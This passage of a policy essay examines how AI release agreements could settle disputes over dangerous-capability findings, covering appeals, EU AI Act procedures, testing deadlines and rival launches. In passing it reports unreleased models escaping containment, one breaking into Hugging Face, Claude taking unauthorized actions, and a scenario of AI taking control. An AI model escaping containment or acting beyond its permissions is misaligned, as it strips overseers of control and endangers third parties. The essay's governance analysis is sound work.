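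Averaging these results would make little sense. They are compatible if AI helps beginners plan an experiment but doesn't help them enough to carry it out. The trial used models from mid-2025 and may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. An adjudicator would first have to decide whether the threshold refers to planning an experiment or carrying it out.

Even assessors who use the same questions may score them differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 63% on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the alarm score of 80%. Astra had refused many of the questions. OpenAI also calculated a cautious upper estimate of 90% by counting refusals as correct answers. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give about 86% here.

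OpenAI used four such tests for the High biological rating. Astra exceeded the alarm score on two of them if refusals counted as failures, and on three if they counted as successes. If the rule had required alarms on more than half the tests, the outcome would therefore have depended on how refusals were counted.

A shared protocol would prevent many of these disputes by specifying the model version, how refusals are treated, the number of attempts and the people used for comparison. CSIS wants CAISI to coordinate protocols that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. SecureBio has published its own assessment principles, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. However, assessors who use the same methods can all miss the same problems, so each should also run some tests of its own.

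If the results still conflict, the assessors can retest the model together, starting with whatever caused the alarm. Suppose any one of the three assessors in the earlier example can raise an alarm, but the parties withhold the model only if a joint rerun confirms it. If the rerun confirms 95% of genuine alarms and rejects 90% of false ones, the group misses 5.8% of models that cross the threshold and wrongly withholds 2.7% of harmless ones. A majority vote wrongly withholds about as many harmless models but misses nearly twice as many that cross the threshold.

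A retest may need new questions if the model could have seen the old ones in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the vulnerabilities. OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor.

Sometimes the assessors should ask a narrower question. The experts who examined ChatGPT agent thought it would particularly help graduate students, while OpenAI's threshold concerned novices. They also thought the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice. A panel could therefore ask whether people with basic training, given the agent and several months, can complete one harmless procedure that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. This could take longer than the developer is willing to wait, in which case what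 happens to the model in the meantime would depend on who bears the burden of proof.

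## How a finding can be challenged and appealed

In June 2026, Anthropic had no formal way to contest the order that made it withdraw two models, so it complied and negotiated. The parties to a release agreement could avoid this situation by setting rules for appeals before any of them has a launch at stake.

### What the rules need to cover

A developer should obviously be able to challenge a finding that its model is over the threshold. It is less obvious that rivals, government institutes and outside evaluators should be able to challenge a clearance, but if only developers can appeal, appeals can only increase the number of models released.

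Suppose a joint body finds that 26 models are over the threshold and is wrong about 8 of them. All 26 developers appeal, and the appeal panel reverses 4 of the 8 wrong findings but also 1 of the 18 correct ones. This releases four harmless models and one dangerous one. If a wrong release does twenty times as much harm as a wrong delay, these appeals have done five times as much harm as good. The panel should therefore reverse a finding only when it can identify a specific mistake or important new evidence, and not because its members would have weighed the same evidence differently. Allowing parties other than the developer to challenge clearances would also catch some of the dangerous models that the body wrongly cleared.

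The agreement should list the permitted grounds, because each calls for a different kind of work:

| Ground | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in testing | A broken tool stopped the model from finishing some tasks | A rerun of those tasks |
| Misread threshold | The testers counted help with planning an experiment, but the threshold covers only carrying it out | A ruling on the wording |
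| New evidence | Someone finds a prompt that greatly improves the model's score | A test of that prompt on the same model |
| Bias | An assessor owned shares in a competitor | A fresh assessment by someone else |

A developer can't show that a test went wrong unless someone on its side sees the prompts, the model's answers and the scoring. But its engineers should not see secret test tasks, and a rival that challenges a clearance should not learn how its competitor built the model. Each side could name a few outside lawyers and technical experts, who would see everything and promise not to pass it on.

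The panel should exclude anyone who worked on the original finding. Three people from a standing list would probably be enough, if the list includes specialists in each kind of danger and people with experience interpreting contracts. The panel also needs a deadline, and the parties have to agree what happens if it is missed. Letting a finding of danger stand seems safer, but the developer would then suffer for the panel's delay, so the agreement should let the developer demand a new panel.

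Whether a model's release has to wait while a challenge is decided depends on what is being challenged. If a developer could release its model while appealing a finding of danger, the finding would protect nobody until the appeal was decided. A pause is harder to justify when someone challenges a decision to clear a model, because a rival could delay any launch by filing a complaint. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can usually shut it down if the challenge succeeds, so a brief preliminary check could come before any pause. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn this way after release, so the pause should start as soon as the challenge is filed.

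Finally, the parties need to specify when a closed case can be reopened. They should allow it if a new way of prompting shows that a cleared model is dangerous, or if it emerges that the developer gave the testers false information.

### Contesting a classification under the EU's AI Act

The EU already has a written procedure for disputes of this kind, although less is at stake. The European Commission classifies some general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk". This classification gives their developers extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks, but does not stop them from releasing the models.

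According to Article 51 in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would pass that number in under twelve days.

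A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the limit or learning that it will. The European Commission (2025) told developers in its guidelines to estimate their total computing power before the main training run begins, so a developer may have to notify the Commission before it has a finished model to test.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. To rebut the presumption, it has to show that the model does not match or exceed the most advanced models. It can use benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The Commission strongly advises adding details of the model's design and training data. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far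 the training went past the limit.

The Commission does not treat "high-impact" as a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving. A developer could therefore lose this argument one year and win it two years later with an equally capable model. That is a strange result if the aim is to control a particular danger, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a more capable one appears.

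The European Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, which makes sense because the classification depends on what the model can do. A release agreement that lets developers sell dangerous models with specified safeguards would need a separate way to challenge a finding that the safeguards are too weak.

Before rejecting a developer's arguments, the Commission sends the developer a draft decision, lets it respond and gives it access to the file. The final decision must include reasons, but neither the law's article on procedure nor the guidelines set a deadline for it. The extra duties apply while the developer waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it tells the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

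The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. The developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and another six months after any refusal to lift the designation. That is a long time in an industry where major releases can be only weeks apart. Each request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation, and the Commission "may decide" to reassess the model but does not have to. A developer that thinks the Commission originally misread a benchmark therefore has no grounds for a reassessment.

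A developer that objects to the original decision normally has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul it. The decision stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it. The judges usually give the Commission some latitude on complicated technical questions and look for clear errors, missing reasons or an unfair procedure. These cases often take more than a year, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. A judgment would still be useful for later models if it settled what the law means.

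### Alerts, evidence and the EU system so far

People other than the developer can prompt the European Commission to act. The most formal route is an alert from its scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. According to the Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification.

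*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) requires a majority of all the panel's members to support an alert, which means 31 votes when there are 60 members. Once the AI Office has all the information it asked for, it has two weeks to process the alert, and it can close the matter without acting. The panel can therefore start an investigation but cannot overrule the Commission. The experts may not work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. If they need information from a developer, a third of the members must authorise the request, and the AI Office must agree that it is necessary and proportionate.

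The Commission adopted more detailed rules in July 2026 for testing models and for cases that could end in a fine. They do not govern classification, but a release agreement could copy several of them. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026):

- the developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages;
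- a few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file, without redactions, but the developer's own employees cannot;
- if those outsiders take a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or within three years afterwards, they must tell the Commission;
- the developer can object to an expert whom the Commission has appointed to test its model, and the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous twelve months;
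- the Commission can reopen a closed case if someone misled it or if the model's risks have changed significantly.

The Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens such a case, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the law. The 21-day minimum doesn't apply to that order. The order resembles a standstill, but a developer that had followed every rule could argue that the Commission had no grounds for it, however dangerous the model was.

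These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The European Commission had begun enforcing the law's requirements for general-purpose models on 2 August, and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers at about the same time (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

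The scientific panel, which the Commission appointed in June, met in person for the first time on 23 November. It had already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published two days later, mentions no formal alert, and no developer seems to have publicly contested a classification. So it is unclear how much evidence would persuade the Commission, or how long it would take to decide.

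### Faster procedures in construction, sport and arms control

People in other fields have had to settle technical disputes in days or weeks. British builders used to go bankrupt while they waited for courts to decide whether a client owed them money. Under a 1996 law, either side of most construction contracts in Great Britain can take a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The adjudicator normally has 28 days to decide, though the parties can allow longer. Both sides must obey the decision until a court or arbitrator makes a final ruling or they agree to settle. Judges generally enforce the decision even if it seems mistaken, provided the adjudicator answered the right question and treated both sides fairly.

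Many construction disputes end there, because the losing side decides a second round isn't worth the money. A release agreement could likewise make a quick decision binding while a slower tribunal considered the case in full. But a developer can't take back published model weights the way a client can recover an overpayment, so a quick decision to withhold a model is much easier to correct than a quick decision to release one.

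The Court of Arbitration for Sport has worked even faster at the Olympics since 1996. It sends a group of arbitrators to each Games, and a panel of them aims to decide a case within about 24 hours of an athlete's application. The panel can work this quickly because the court chooses the arbitrators and writes the procedure before anyone has a complaint. Panels generally refuse to review a referee's judgement about what happened during an event unless there is evidence of bad faith.

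In February 2022 one of these panels let the Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva compete in Beijing after a positive drug test. The panel decided only whether she could skate while the doping case continued. Almost two years later, the court found that she had broken the doping rules and disqualified her. The panel was not necessarily wrong to let her skate, since it had to decide before the event and without the full evidence. Similarly, a release agreement could have one person decide within a day whether a launch should wait and a panel decide later whether the model is over the threshold. The first decision should depend heavily on whether the developer could withdraw the model afterwards.

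Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member country that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote against it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. Blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, so a government can't protect an ally by abstaining or asking for more time.

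The same rule could apply to a retest. If a party challenged a clearance, the joint body would repeat the disputed tests unless enough of the other parties objected within 12 hours. The convention excludes the accuser and the accused from the vote but sets the threshold at three quarters of the whole council. In an agreement among six developers, that would require five votes when only four developers could vote, so nobody could block a retest. The parties should instead count only those allowed to vote, which would make the threshold three out of four.

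No country requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but governments also seem to have been reluctant to accuse one another or invite an accusation in return. Developers that buy computing power from one another, or have the same investors, might be just as reluctant.

### A disputed model, day by day

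Suppose six developers have agreed to withhold any model that completes at least 20 of 40 secret hacking tasks. They treat the count as decisive and let a joint body run the tests with any tools a real attacker could easily get. One of them, Alder, wants to release a new model.

- *Day 0.* The joint body reports that Alder's model completed 22 tasks. Alder has to hold the model back, and all the parties have three days to challenge the finding.
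- *Day 1.* Two outside experts working for Alder promise secrecy and read the test records. They notice that in six tasks the testers had left a password in a file that the model could open.
- *Day 3.* Alder files a 15-page challenge. It complains about the passwords, and also that a tester restarted a crashed program during three other tasks, which the model then completed. Alder argues that the threshold covers only what a model can do without help.
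- *Day 4.* The body draws three panel members by lot from its standing list. Alder objects to one who worked for a competitor nine months ago, and the body draws a replacement.
- *Days 5 to 7.* Testers who had no part in the original assessment remove the passwords and repeat the six tasks, with the same number of attempts. The model had completed five of them and now completes two, so its total falls from 22 to 19.
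- *Day 8.* This is the last day for new evidence. A government institute submits a free hacking tool that someone published the week before.
- *Days 9 and 10.* The testers give the model this tool and repeat the 21 tasks it has failed. It completes three more, which brings the total back to 22. Alder's experts see the results and have two days to reply.
- *Day 13.* After a short hearing, the panel accepts the complaint about the passwords. It rejects the complaint about the restarts, because an attacker would restart a crashed program too. It also counts the results with the new tool, so the model is still over the threshold.
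- *Day 14.* The body publishes the count and the panel's reasons, but not the tasks. Alder must continue to withhold the model, though it can take the case to a full arbitration that may last several months.

Alder was right about the faulty tests but still lost because of a tool the institute submitted. If the panel had ignored the tool, it would have cleared a model that anyone could push over the threshold with a free download. The agreement prevented this by allowing tools that an attacker could easily get. Alder might reasonably feel that the institute had unfairly changed the test, since the tool didn't exist when the body began testing, but Alder had fair warning of the rule.

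The Day 8 deadline also matters because without it, the institute could have found another tool on Day 12, Alder could have replied with another faulty task, and the panel might never have finished. A tool that appeared after the deadline could still be a reason to reopen the case. If Alder's model were already on sale by then, the agreement would have to specify whether Alder must withdraw it or only add safeguards.

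### Challenges meant to delay or exhaust

A rival could file a weak challenge just to keep a cleared model off the market. If each challenge paused the release for two weeks, five rivals filing one after another could delay it by ten. The parties can keep these delays from adding up by setting a single deadline for all challenges to the same finding and hearing them together.

One panel member could also check within a day whether a complaint, if true, would change the result. Suppose a model completed 8 of the 40 tasks, and a rival complains that a broken tool spoiled two others. Even if the model had completed both, its total would be 10, below the threshold of 20. The panel member could reject this complaint without a standstill.

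Such checks will sometimes fail. Suppose a two-week delay is worth $20 million to a rival, and a baseless challenge has a 10% chance of passing the check. The rival would gain $2 million on average by filing, so a $50,000 fee would not deter it. If the body fined the rival each time a baseless challenge failed the check, the fine would have to exceed about $2.2 million to deter it.

A fine that large would also deter honest challengers, particularly a small nonprofit evaluator that had found a real problem. The panel should therefore fine only those who file a challenge they know to be baseless, and scale the fine to their revenue. Similarly, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council considers whether a country that has abused its right to request an inspection should pay some of the cost.

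Developers can also abuse appeals by appealing repeatedly until the body gives up or makes a mistake. If each appeal has an independent 10% chance of wrongly reversing a correct finding, a developer that appeals five times has a 41% chance of getting a dangerous model released. One quick appeal for each finding, and possibly a full arbitration, should be enough. After that, a developer would need new evidence. The EU's six-month wait also limits repeated appeals, but a release agreement could let developers appeal again sooner if an independent evaluator first confirmed that their evidence was new and important.

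Even with only one appeal per model, six developers that each released four major models a year could bring 24 appeals, which would occupy one panel for 336 days at two weeks each. A developer could make an appeal take longer by submitting thousands of pages. The EU's 50-page limit helps only partly, because annexes of supporting evidence generally don't count towards it if they are proportionate. A panel could also require each side to name the ten documents it relies on most, and charge a developer for the time spent reading any others.

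Confidentiality claims can also slow a case down. In EU proceedings for fines, the European Commission can ask a company to justify each claim that a document is confidential. If the company doesn't reply, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential. A joint body could adopt the same rule, with an exception for instructions that would help someone carry out an attack.

A developer might also try to escape a finding by retraining the model slightly and presenting it as a new one. The EU's guidelines make this harder by treating everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as the same model. In a release agreement, a finding of danger could similarly apply to all later versions until the developer showed the dangerous ability was gone. A clearance should not carry over to later versions, since further training can make a model much more capable.

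These limits are meant to discourage bad challenges, but too few challenges could be just as serious a problem. Outside evaluators may not want to upset a developer that controls their access, and rivals may want to avoid a dispute. The joint body could address this by paying an independent team to challenge one in ten clearances, chosen at random. Nobody would have to make an accusation, and after a few years the parties would have some idea of how often the body cleared models it should have stopped.

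## Deciding when a rival is about to release

Alder, the invented developer in the appeal above, lost two weeks of sales while the panel worked. If a competitor had launched a similar model on Day 7, Alder would have lost much more, because customers who wanted a better model could have bought the competitor's instead of waiting. Some would have rebuilt their software around that model and never come back.

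A rival's approaching launch also puts pressure on the assessors. They know that each extra day of delay hurts the developer more, and the developer will urge them to decide on whatever evidence they have. If the agreement specifies what happens if the assessors miss the deadline, anyone who prefers that outcome has a reason to stall.

Medicine offers some evidence that a deadline alone can make decisions worse. The US Food and Drug Administration has target dates for reviewing new drugs. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the agency approved just before these dates were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Reviewers seem to have hurried even though a drug did not win automatic approval if the agency missed the date. The agency disputed the study's data.

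### Twenty-one days of testing and ten days to a launch

Suppose two developers, Birch and Cedar, belong to the same release agreement. Assessors testing Birch's finished model suspect it can take over hospital computer networks, and they need 21 days to find out. Cedar will launch a model of similar general ability in 10 days. The joint body cleared Cedar's model last month, using tests that didn't cover hospital networks.

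Waiting costs Birch $2 million a day while neither model is on sale. After Cedar launches, waiting costs Birch $15 million a day, all of which goes to Cedar. Over the last 11 days of testing, that comes to $165 million.

| Rule | What happens on day 10 | Which developer gains | Who benefits if testing drags on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at the deadline | Both models go on sale, unless the assessors have already found Birch's to be over the threshold | Birch, which keeps the $165 million | Birch |
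| Hold at the deadline | Only Cedar's model goes on sale | Cedar, which takes the $165 million | Cedar |
| Hold both models | Neither goes on sale until day 21 | Neither | Developers outside the agreement |

Releasing at the deadline is the riskiest rule for the public. Suppose Birch's model has a one-in-five chance of being over the threshold, and that 21 days of testing would catch a model over the threshold 90% of the time, but 10 days would catch it only 50% of the time. Cutting the testing from 21 days to 10 would then raise the chance that Birch releases a dangerous model from 2% to 10%. Birch could raise it further by answering the assessors' questions slowly.

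If the agreement keeps Birch's model from being released at the deadline, Birch will want to cooperate and will probably submit its next model earlier. But each extra week of testing is now worth $105 million to Cedar, and Cedar could easily pay for a technical report that raises new doubts about Birch's model. The rule may also do little to protect hospitals, because Cedar's model is already being sold and may be able to take over their networks if Birch's can.

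Holding both models solves these two problems, though Cedar could fairly complain that it had passed every test the agreement required. The assessors would also have two companies pressing them to clear the models quickly. As with coordinated pausing, a developer that had fallen behind could submit an alarming, half-finished model just to stop the leader's launch. The agreement could prevent this by holding a second model only if the first is ready for sale and both are likely to have the ability in question. Assessors could often check whether Cedar's model is likely to have it by running a short version of the disputed test before day 10.

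A joint hold therefore makes most sense when the assessors worry about an ability that similar models tend to share. If the problem is specific to Birch, such as a broken safeguard, there is no good reason to stop Cedar.

Whichever rule the parties choose, they should count only the days on which the assessors have working access and answers to their questions. Similarly, a merger under European review can go ahead if the European Commission misses its deadline, but the Commission can pause the deadline when the companies fail to supply information it needs.

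### How much time testers get

Twenty-one calendar days is about 15 business days, and the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of a model. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025.

When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that it, too, had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that month that some testers now got only days, whereas GPT-4's testers had had six months. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

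According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can try standard prompts and public tests, and will often find only the obvious problems. They usually can't design new tests, build the software the model needs to perform at its best, or repeat a test that failed. These limits matter most in disputes, because disputes often begin when standard tests give unclear results.

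Some evaluators had more time in 2026. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, which was still half of what the EU's code recommends. The American framework allows the government up to 30 days before a model's first limited release. These periods are not strictly comparable, since an evaluator with good access may learn more in one week than one with less access learns in four.

Longer testing has a drawback besides delay. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may change its model considerably over 20 business days, so evaluators may assess a version that the developer never releases.

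### Rival-release clauses

Some safety frameworks already include a rival-release clause, which lets a developer relax its own safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them.

OpenAI has the most detailed clause. Under its 2025 framework, it can lower its safeguards if another developer's model has reached the High or Critical level without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then:

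- judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledge the change;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this claim.

The change can apply only to the kind of capability concerned, so a competitor's carelessness about biology would not justify weaker protection against hacking. OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met, presumably through the same process it uses for its other safeguards.

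The framework's clause covers a competitor that develops *or* releases such a model, but OpenAI's public announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a release. The difference could matter in the days before a rival's launch, though OpenAI would struggle to rigorously confirm anything about a model it couldn't use.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. OpenAI's conditions make the clause harder to use than the short public summary might suggest. But the promise to remain "more protective" requires little if the competitor has almost no safeguards. The main constraint is then the judgement about overall risk, and OpenAI could argue that its model adds little danger because attackers can already use the competitor's.

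OpenAI may not need the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group also considers competitors' models and their safeguards in its ordinary judgement of whether OpenAI's own safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not apply the clause's three conditions to that judgement.

These rules may soon change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

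Anthropic's policy is structured differently. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, explains that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and instead promised to match competitors' safeguards if they are more effective and it can adopt them at similar cost. A competitor with more effective safeguards can therefore lead Anthropic to strengthen its own. GovAI at first worried that dropping the commitment to pause would make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

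A careless competitor can also free Anthropic from its promise to delay a highly capable model, because the promise applies only if every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. If there are five such competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to show this, the chance that all five can is only about 33%. Anthropic's executives decide whether to go ahead, but they need approval from the board and the trust if their decision relies heavily on the risks from competitors' models.

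In the February 2025 version of its framework, since revised, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not say how many would have to do so, or how anyone would establish that they had.

Under clauses like these, a dispute over one developer's model can quickly expand to include a rival's. If an assessor questions Birch's safeguards, Birch can reply that Cedar's model is just as dangerous and has weaker safeguards. Somebody then has to assess Cedar's model, which may take another 21 days. It is fairly quick to show that safeguards are weak, since a few prompts that get past them may be enough. It takes much longer to establish that the two models are equally capable, and Birch can test only the version that Cedar sells to the public.

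Birch would also benefit from concluding that Cedar had been careless. A release agreement should therefore have the joint body decide whether the conditions of such a clause are met, and Birch should keep its safeguards in place until the body decides. Birch would lose some sales while it waited, but otherwise each developer could use its own poor opinion of the other as a reason to lower its standards.

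### A rival outside the agreement

The parties can't order an outside developer to wait, so they have to decide how its launch would affect their own obligations. If the launch freed all of them, any company in the world could end the agreement by releasing one dangerous model. If it had no effect, the parties might spend years holding back models that were no more dangerous than one already on sale.

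The parties could instead lift the restriction only for models no more dangerous than the outsider's. Suppose the threshold is 20 of 40 hacking tasks, as in Alder's case, and an assessor confirms that an outsider's newly released model completes 24. A party could then release a model that scores 22 but not one that scores 35, and would have to keep whatever safeguards it already had. A series of reckless outsiders could still raise the permitted level repeatedly, so the parties should have to agree to each increase, even if they sometimes withhold a model for longer than is useful.

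The problem is worse if the outsider plans an open-weight release, because nobody can recall the weights. A finding made a week after the release is too late to keep attackers from getting them.

Assessors also have more work before an open-weight release, since users can retrain the model. OpenAI's framework calls for further training during tests if the company plans to release the weights, and it counts publishing an existing model's weights as a change that may require a new assessment. A developer bound by an agreement should therefore submit a model early if it plans to release the weights, and should not be able to publish them just because the assessors ran out of time.

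A developer outside the agreement doesn't have to submit anything. The parties could offer it free, confidential testing, which a small company with few safety staff might accept. If it refused, they could alert a government with power over it, or warn the makers of vulnerable software. They could also use their own unreleased models to find and fix the flaws that the outsider's model would probably exploit. This would not stop the release but could make it less harmful.

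A developer may still have a reason to withhold a model after a rival releases the weights of a similar one. The rival's model may need expensive hardware, for example, while the withheld one would be available to anyone with a web browser. But this reason is weaker than it was before the rival's release, and a developer that has already lost customers will not find it very persuasive.

Persuading likely outsiders to join would be better. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Chinese companies might accept a short delay because they are already several months behind and a few more weeks would make little difference to them. They would also gain if the leading American companies slowed down more than they did. The American companies might see that as a reason to refuse.

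### Earlier testing and staged access

Cedar's launch date became a deadline for Birch's assessors partly because they started late. If they had tested a nearly finished version two weeks earlier, they could have spent the ten days before the launch repeating the most important tests on the final version. They would still have needed to repeat them because the last stage of training can change a model's abilities.

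On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilot projects inside the company with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The assessors examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems, and the rules for the pilots cover disputes. The assessors could start work on a new model before anyone has announced a launch date.

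Developers have also interrupted training after safety incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic paused some of its training environments after similar incidents to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These pauses did not settle whether a finished model was too dangerous to release. Pausing during training also loses fewer immediate sales than pausing in the week of a launch, although it may delay the launch.

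If testing isn't finished when a rival launches, staged access can reduce the developer's losses. Birch could sell its model to a few approved customers while the assessors continued. If those customers accounted for a third of the sales at stake, Birch would lose $110 million instead of $165 million, and would have less reason to rush the assessors. The assessors could also learn from how people used the model.

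Staged access is safer when the danger comes from misuse by the public than when the model itself might act against its users. It also only works if the customers are trustworthy and secure, and if they use the model on Birch's servers. If Birch gave them the weights, it would have to trust every one of them not to lose a copy.

### Standstills and the 14-day wait

A standstill gives the assessors a fixed period in which nobody may release the disputed model. In the invented case it could last 21 days, with a single extension of seven days if the assessors explained in writing what they still needed to learn. A fast appeal panel could deal with complaints about the extension.

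The parties must also decide what happens if the assessment is unfinished on the last day. If the default were always release or always withholding, one side would have a reason to stall. They could instead let the result depend on the evidence so far. If the assessors had found a specific danger and not yet ruled it out, the developer would keep withholding the model. If they had found nothing alarming but wanted more tests, the developer could begin staged access. Assessors might still rush in the last few days, as the drug reviewers seem to have done, but an unfinished test would not automatically lead to a full release.

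Anthropic adopted a different kind of fixed wait on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is an experiment and could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

During the 14-day wait, Anthropic could sell the model, but its own researchers could not use it to improve the next one. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. Because the wait does not restrict release, it would not settle the dispute between Birch and Cedar.

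Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that after six more generations of models, Anthropic will no longer be able to stop its AI from taking control. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. He calls even this optimistic, because it assumes that nobody makes progress during the waits. Amodei's proposal for the whole industry, a wait of 60 to 90 days, would give between 360 and 540 days on the same assumptions.

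Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever others do. Amodei would reject the premise, since he thinks that developers can build AI safely and that pausing would let authoritarian states get ahead. Readers who share Amodei's view can still doubt that 14 days is enough. Fourteen calendar days is ten business days, which is how long METR had with Mythos 5.1. Evaluators with that little time tend to find only obvious problems.

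What Anthropic does during the wait may matter more than how long it lasts. Even a short wait could prevent a serious mistake if outsiders test the model and Anthropic extends the wait when they find a problem. The wait will achieve very little if Anthropic's researchers only prepare experiments to run on day 15.

Anthropic has also accepted a longer delay on its own. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its chief executive called the six-week delay to its next model "very substantial". In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) described it for CNN as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Lotz described a delay in pretraining. Either way, Anthropic risked letting competitors overtake it in that time. A company may do this once for its own reasons,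 but the other parties to an agreement can't count on it to do so whenever a rival is about to launch.

### Matched holds

A matched hold shares the burden of delay by making competitors wait for the same length of time. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a version that doesn't require anyone to find a model dangerous. Each developer would leave a minimum gap between its major releases, not counting small updates. The gap might start at two weeks and grow by two weeks after each release, reaching 12 weeks with the sixth. It would stop growing at a limit of 12 or 24 weeks.

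Outsiders can easily check such a rule because launch dates are public. With a 12-week gap, 21 days of testing would take only a quarter of the time between releases, so Birch's assessors could probably finish before anyone was ready to launch. If a company outside the agreement raced ahead, the parties could shorten the gap together instead of abandoning it.

But a gap can't establish that a model is safe. A developer could wait 12 weeks, do no serious testing and release a dangerous model on schedule. The rule also applies separately to each developer, so Cedar might still be free to launch during Birch's assessment. Besides the gap, the parties would need a joint hold for cases where assessors find a danger that similar models might share.

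The leading companies are at least discussing common rules. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, says that Amodei wanted common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. OpenAI can adopt its own safeguards without either, but agreeing with competitors on when to sell a product would still carry antitrust risk. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

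The companies would find it easier to agree on a matched hold before any of them knew whose model it would stop first. Once Cedar has announced a launch date and Birch's model is under investigation, Cedar stands to lose $165 million by agreeing.
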